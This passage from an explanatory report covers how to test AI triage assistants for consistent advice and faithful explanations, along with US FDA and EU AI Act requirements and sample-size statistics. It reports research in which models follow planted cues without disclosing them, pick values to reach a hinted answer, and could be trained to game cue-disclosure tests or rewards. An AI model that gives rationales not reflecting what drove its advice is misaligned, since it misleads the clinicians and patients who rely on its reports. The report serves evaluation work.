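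Prompting helped much less than training. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its score on general-knowledge questions by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Raising the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss-120b made little difference.

### Computing the recommendation from the written reasoning

In another design, a conventional computer program makes the final decision instead of the language model. As an invented example, suppose a hospital writes a program that recommends an ambulance if chest pressure has lasted more than 15 minutes and has not eased with rest. The model reads the man's message and fills in a form with "duration: 40 minutes" and "eased with rest: no". The program then applies the rule and displays it with the completed form.

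The same form always produces the same recommendation, and the program displays the exact rule and facts it used. Anyone can change "no" to "yes" on the form and see whether the recommendation changes. The man can also check the two facts himself, which he could not do with an unexplained judgement about his heart.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the model filled in the form. If a triage nurse writes that the man "claims" the pressure has not eased, the model might enter "unclear", and he might not get an ambulance. The displayed rationale would report the entry correctly but would not show that the word "claims" had caused it. A referring doctor's guess that the man has a muscle strain could affect the entries in the same way.

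Small errors also add up. If a rule uses six facts, and the model extracts each one identically from two wordings 98% of the time, all six will match in only about 89% of cases (0.98⁶). A tester can find the mismatches by comparing the forms, including those that do not change the recommendation.

A model that writes a new program for each patient has more room to be unfaithful. It could set the threshold at 60 minutes to fit an answer it was already likely to give, much as Claude chose an intermediate value to reach the hinted answer in the trigonometry problem. The model might also simulate the program instead of running it. Cheah and colleagues describe FLARE, a system in which a language model translates a question into a logic program and then simulates its steps. Comparing the simulation with a real run can expose errors, but only a real run guarantees that the program produced the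 answer. Finally, a model that rewrites the program's output as a friendly message could soften "call an ambulance now" into "consider getting checked".

Citations to retrieved sources give weaker assurance. If the reply cites a guideline on chest pain, the clinician can check whether the guideline supports the advice. But the model may have chosen the advice first and then cited a matching passage, and only a deletion test could reveal this.

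### When the score improves and the explanations do not

Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers who rely on cue tests may train models to mention hints instead of reporting what drove their answers. A model could pass a simple test by writing "the referring doctor's opinion influenced this advice" whenever a referral letter contains an opinion. To guard against this, Cheah and colleagues penalise mentions of details that had no effect on the answer, and Hase and Potts penalise reasoning that misleads the reader.

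Hase and Potts found a subtler problem in their own reward, which gives extra weight to cases where the reasoning corrects a reader's wrong guess. The model followed the cue in most of these cases, so if the weight is too high, the model can increase its reward by following cues more often and admitting it. They chose a weight that kept cue following roughly constant in larger models.

Gains often failed to carry over to other kinds of influence. In Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one, even though training included such cues. This matters in medicine, where a referral letter may say "unlikely to be cardiac" without offering another diagnosis. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between planted cues and more general changes to a question, and training directly on the general changes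 raised prediction accuracy by only about two points.

Cheah and colleagues found little transfer between inserted words and opinions. Llama scored 0.18 on opinions after training on inserted words alone, but training on opinions did not help with inserted words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction.

The medical gains were measured on exam questions and X-rays, where the answer is a letter or a yes or no. They may not extend to written replies to worried patients, and they may not last when a model is updated. When Gupta and colleagues briefly trained their consistency-trained models further on harmless general instructions, all of them began to follow cues more often. The original models did too, which suggests that the further training was largely responsible and that a hospital should repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

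## What to test before deployment

### The US rule on reviewing a recommendation

In the United States, a developer can keep some medical software outside device regulation by letting doctors check its reasons. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
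- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaces a version from 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this leaves the FDA's overall approach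 unchanged, and the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

An emergency triage assistant cannot use the exemption. The FDA reasons that a professional who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. If the assistant advises patients directly, it is a medical device regardless of the reasons it gives.

A tool that suggests arthritis treatments to a doctor could qualify. For such tools, the FDA recommends describing the method, data and validation studies in plain language, and identifying missing patient information in the output. One of the FDA's examples fails the fourth condition partly because the doctor cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

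In its guidance, the FDA comes close to asking for a faithful rationale, but it does not ask the developer to show that the listed variables influenced the recommendation. Developers of conventional software can identify these variables from the code, but a language model can list plausible variables that had no effect. The FDA also does not ask for evidence that the recommendation stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

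### What the FDA may ask for next

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper would place each product on a grid by how strongly the product directs action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain sits high on this grid, even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its position.

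The paper proposes ten areas for testing. One covers whether advice stays stable across repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in input order and long conversations. Others cover recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty and performing equally well for different groups of patients. None of the ten, as Innolitics lists them, covers whether an explanation reflects what produced the advice.

None of this is binding yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the FDA's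 discussion paper.

There is little regulatory precedent. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, while Innolitics names one, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two may differ on what counts as regulated use. Innolitics says that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the decisions. If so, the clearance is weak precedent for a model that makes the decisions itself.

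### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and inconsistencies. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone, that person has a right under Article 86 to have the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

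The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 15 gives a regulator grounds to ask whether advice stays the same when the prompt is reworded, but it sets no test and no acceptable flip rate. The Act also doesn't require evidence that the model's rationales are faithful. A hospital could answer a patient's request for an explanation by passing on the model's own rationale. If that rationale were false, it would hardly be the "clear and meaningful" explanation that Article 86 requires, but the patient and the hospital probably wouldn't find out.

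The right to an explanation also has a gap for chatbot advice. The man with chest pressure can ask why a hospital's system put him at the back of the queue. But if a chatbot tells him to see his doctor next week and he stays at home, it is doubtful that any organisation has made a decision about him.

### A test sequence for a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital wants to put a triage assistant on its website. Patients describe their symptoms in their own words. The assistant tells them whether to call an ambulance, go to the emergency department, be seen today, see a doctor this week or stay at home, and explains why.

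The sequence below combines published methods. No regulator prescribes it, and none of the studies it draws on ran every step on one product.

| Step | What the hospital does | Support in published work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define decisions and errors | Lists the advice the assistant can give and the mistakes that would harm patients | Good: the choice of scale changed results in triage studies |
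| 2. Write equivalent versions | Rewords each case as patients might, and has a clinician check every rewrite | Good: several medical studies |
| 3. Measure repeat noise | Sends the same message several times | Good: several studies, many of them medical |
| 4. Compare with physicians | Has doctors answer the same cases | One large study, on older models |
| 5. Change decisive facts | Alters a fact that should change the advice | Mostly exam questions |
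| 6. Plant realistic cues | Adds a relative's remark or a doctor's opinion, and checks whether the reply admits its influence | Triage cases for the effect on advice, exam questions for disclosure |
| 7. Check the explanations | Asks clinicians to judge urgency from the explanation alone | Weak: excerpts from ChatGPT Health suggest that it would catch some errors |
| 8. Run a trial with users | Records what people decide to do after using the assistant | One large trial with the public, smaller ones with doctors |
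| 9. Repeat after updates | Runs the earlier steps again when the model changes | Indirect: brief further training changed how often small models followed cues |

The hospital should test the assistant that patients will use, with its instructions, search tools and interface. The law firm WSGR explains that the FDA takes the same view in its paper, because all of these can change what a model does. The provider's scores for the model alone are not a substitute for this testing.

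Testing for consistency before running a patient trial can save money. If an assistant gives different triage advice in response to the same message one time in five, it has already failed, and there is little point in recruiting patients for a trial of it.

### Writing and scoring the cases

The list of possible advice needs an option for same-day care, which the four-letter scale in the ChatGPT Health study lacked. The hospital also has to decide in advance how to score conditional advice, such as "go to hospital if your glucose is above 250". One option is to score what a patient would do if they followed the whole reply, and to record separately whether they could carry out the check.

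Tests should score missed emergencies and unnecessary emergency referrals separately. *Sense and Sensitivity* uses a harm rate and an overburden rate, and found models that did well on one and badly on the other. The FDA's paper also treats an assistant that sends everyone to the emergency department as harmful.

A clinician checking the rewrites needs to know the common errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues replaced eight of their 60 rewrites. Four had softened the signs of urgency, two had made the timing between symptoms and test results less clear, one had changed the narrator from the patient to a relative, and one had added the sentence "I don't have labs". All of these changes would read naturally in a patient's message, so an automatic check for similar meaning could easily miss them.

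For the comparison with physicians, one panel should set the correct answers and a different panel should take the test, so that no doctor is graded against their own votes. A third group of doctors should answer a few of the cases unchanged, to measure how often doctors disagree on identical wording.

Each changed-fact case needs its own correct answer, agreed before anyone sees the assistant's replies. For the man with chest pressure, the hospital might change his age to 19 and his pain to a two-second twinge, which should lower the urgency. It might also start with a harmless muscle strain and add sweating and jaw pain, which should raise the urgency. An assistant that always recommends an ambulance would pass the second test but fail the first.

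Cues should sometimes be right, so that an assistant cannot look ideal by ignoring every opinion.

Scoring thousands of prose replies will probably require a language model as judge. The FDA's paper allows this but says the judge should be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. The judge also needs a precise question, such as what each reply literally recommends. Clinicians can set the correct recommendation for each case beforehand.

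### How many cases are enough

Suppose the assistant sends every emergency patient in the test to hospital. Its failure rate could still be above zero, and the highest rate that fits the result, at 95% confidence, is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Here n is the number of independent emergencies. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. The table also includes two results with failures, which need a longer formula.

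| Independent emergencies | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% |

A rule that allows no failures in 300 cases will also reject some good products. An assistant that misses one emergency in 1,000 would pass only 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). The hospital could allow one or two failures, but it would then have to accept a higher limit on the failure rate or test more cases.

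The formula requires a judge that catches every failure. If the judge catches only 80%, finding no failures in 300 cases puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.2%.

"Independent" is the hardest condition to meet, because versions of the same case tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction is:

Effective number of cases = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of responses, m is the number of responses per vignette, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same vignette. ρ is 1 if those responses always agree and 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different vignettes. The headline figure for ChatGPT Health came from 64 responses to four vignettes. With ρ = 0.8, these provide about as much information as 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.8), or about five, independent cases.

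The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. The failures reported for the four vignettes in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* imply a correlation of about 0.62, which makes the 64 responses equivalent to about six independent cases, but four vignettes are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If all 64 responses were independent, the 95% interval around the under-triage rate of 51.6% would run from about 39% to 64%. With five effective cases, which is what a correlation of 0.8 implies, it runs from roughly 7% to 96%.

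The same mistake could lead a hospital to overestimate a model's safety. Suppose it tests 20 emergencies in 15 wordings each, and none of the 300 replies fails. If replies to the same emergency have a correlation of 0.8, the 300 replies give only as much information as about 25 independent cases, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 11%. Treating all 300 as independent would wrongly put it below 1%.

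Extra wordings are still useful because they show whether the advice changes with the phrasing. If an assistant gives the right advice 80% of the time, testing 300 cases with two wordings and two runs of each wording gives the average difference between the wordings a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the test would usually detect an average shift of 7 points. The hospital therefore needs many different patients for both questions, with a few wordings per patient and a few runs of each wording.

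Paying the clinicians costs much more than generating the model's replies. If three doctors spend two minutes each on 600 cases, setting the correct answers takes 60 hours of their time, and checking the rewrites adds to that.

### When a good average hides a dangerous case

In the clear cases of the ChatGPT Health study, 9.0% of responses under-triaged the patient overall, but 87.5% did so for the asthma patient. The overall rate also doesn't reflect an error in the opposite direction, where 31 of 32 responses sent a young adult with probable haemorrhoids to a doctor although the physicians thought monitoring at home was enough.

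The study's results on suicidal thoughts are more disturbing. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis notice in 41 of 224 responses (18%). For a patient who had identified a method of suicide, the notice appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included laboratory values and vital signs. For another patient, who had passive suicidal thoughts and no method, the notice appeared in all 16 responses when the message included measurements. The overall rate doesn't show that adding test results could switch the notice off for a patient at higher risk.

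Hospitals should therefore report results for each kind of emergency as well as overall. To show a failure rate below 2% for each of ten kinds of emergency, a hospital would need 150 cases of each without a failure, or 1,500 in all. A compromise that needs fewer cases is to list the emergencies that the assistant must never miss and test it on perhaps 30 varied patients for each. A single failure would then stop the launch until someone has found the cause, though a test without failures would only show that the rate for that emergency is below about 10%.

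### Who decides what is acceptable

No published standard sets an acceptable number of missed emergencies, so someone has to choose one. Converting the rates into numbers of patients helps. If 10,000 people use the assistant each month and 200 of them have an emergency, under-triage of 1% means two missed emergencies a month. Over-triage of 10% among the other 9,800 means 980 people going to hospital or a doctor sooner than they need to. Reducing missed emergencies will often increase these early visits.

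A vendor has an interest in lenient thresholds, and a hospital that has already signed a contract may have one too. It is probably fairest for clinicians and patients with no stake in the purchase to set the thresholds in writing before the first test. The FDA's paper also supports fixing acceptance criteria in advance.

Who should be responsible for meeting the limits is also disputed. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That is true of tests that need the model's internals. But the hospital knows better how its patients write and how long they would wait for an appointment, so it cannot leave all the testing to the developer.

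One can also set the threshold relative to current care. WSGR lists several comparisons the FDA is considering, including a panel of clinicians, ordinary clinical performance, and the care patients would get without the device, which might be a delayed appointment or nothing. An assistant that misses 3% of emergencies compares poorly with a good triage nurse, but it may compare very well with the care available at night in a town with no nurse to call.

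I would treat a repeated failure on a recognisable group of patients as disqualifying, even if the assistant's overall error rate is lower than the nurses'. When one nurse underestimates a patient's condition, the next may judge it better, but an assistant that misjudges a certain kind of asthma attack will tend to do so every time, at every hospital that uses it.

A minimum disclosure rate, such as requiring replies to mention 90% of the cues that influenced them, would be arbitrary because no trial has linked disclosure rates to patient outcomes. A limit on the influence itself is easier to defend. The hospital could require that a relative's reassurance almost never changes the advice from "go to hospital" to something less urgent. It could also publish the disclosure rate for the doctors who will read the replies.

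### Testing without the reasoning trace

The hospital can run every step in the table without the trace, because each step needs only messages and replies. Without the full trace, however, it cannot check whether the trace disclosed a cue that the reply left out. A provider's summary of the trace is not enough for this check. If the summary omits the referring doctor's opinion, the model may never have written about it, or the summarising model may have dropped it.

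An advisory committee to the FDA recommended that developers measure repeatability and reproducibility before a product goes on sale, but noted that this may be difficult when another company supplies the underlying model. The supplier may change the model between runs, so the hospital should ask for a fixed version and for notice of any change.

The FDA is also considering a voluntary file in which model developers would give it confidential information. According to Innolitics, the file could include training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each product's maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The file could usefully include the results of tests on the raw trace, which the hospital cannot run itself but the supplier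 can. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### The trial and the months after launch

The FDA's paper describes several ways to test a product in conditions closer to real use. The hospital could run the assistant on old messages from patients whose outcomes it knows. It could then record the assistant's advice on new messages without showing it to anyone, and have trained actors play patients. None of these tests shows what a frightened person does with the reply, so the hospital also needs a randomised trial with members of the public, like the one by Bean and colleagues.

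WSGR reports that the FDA would consider three kinds of monitoring after launch: repeating the tests on a schedule and after changes to the model, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for gradual decline. The agency asks whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before launch. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, argues that it could, because a study before launch tests only one version of the product and monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

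The case for relying on monitoring is weaker for triage. Monitoring finds a missed heart attack only after the patient has followed the advice, and perhaps never, since a patient who stays at home may not appear in the hospital's records. Reviewing a random sample of conversations is also an inefficient way to find rare errors. In the invented hospital with two missed emergencies among 10,000 conversations a month, a review of 500 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including either emergency. Monitoring is still essential, but it works better as an addition to a large test before launch than as a replacement for one.

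When the model changes, the hospital should rerun the old cases and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version passed all 300 emergencies and the new one fails three. That difference could be chance (p = 0.25), but the hospital should still rerun those three cases many times, because the new version may always get one of them wrong. It should also keep some cases secret and add new ones, since published cases may be in the model's training data.

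### Health benchmarks and reporting guidelines

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) is closer to real advice than a licensing exam is. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria that a model judge uses to score the replies. It also measures reliability with worst-at-k, which is the expected score of the worst of k answers to the same conversation, averaged over all conversations.

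Worst-at-k is a demanding test of repeat noise, but it scores repeated replies to the same text. If a model always sent the man with chest pressure to hospital when he wrote tidily, but never when he didn't, its worst-at-k score for the tidy message would not drop. Taking the worst score across several equivalent wordings would reveal the problem.

The criteria also apply to the reply itself, so they can penalise an explanation that is wrong or leaves out a warning, but not a medically sound one that had no bearing on the advice. *MedOmni-45°* comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it plants cues and checks whether the model discloses them, though it uses multiple-choice questions. *Sense and Sensitivity* covers changes in wording and includes a comparison with physicians, but it scores the decisions and not the reasons for them.

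TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025, is a guideline for reporting studies of language models in healthcare. Its checklist of 19 main items covers details such as the model version, the prompts and the settings. These details matter for prompt-sensitivity because nobody can repeat a test without the exact wording. However, the guideline does not require researchers to run particular tests, so a study could follow it closely after trying only one wording of each case and without checking whether any of the model's reasons affected its advice.
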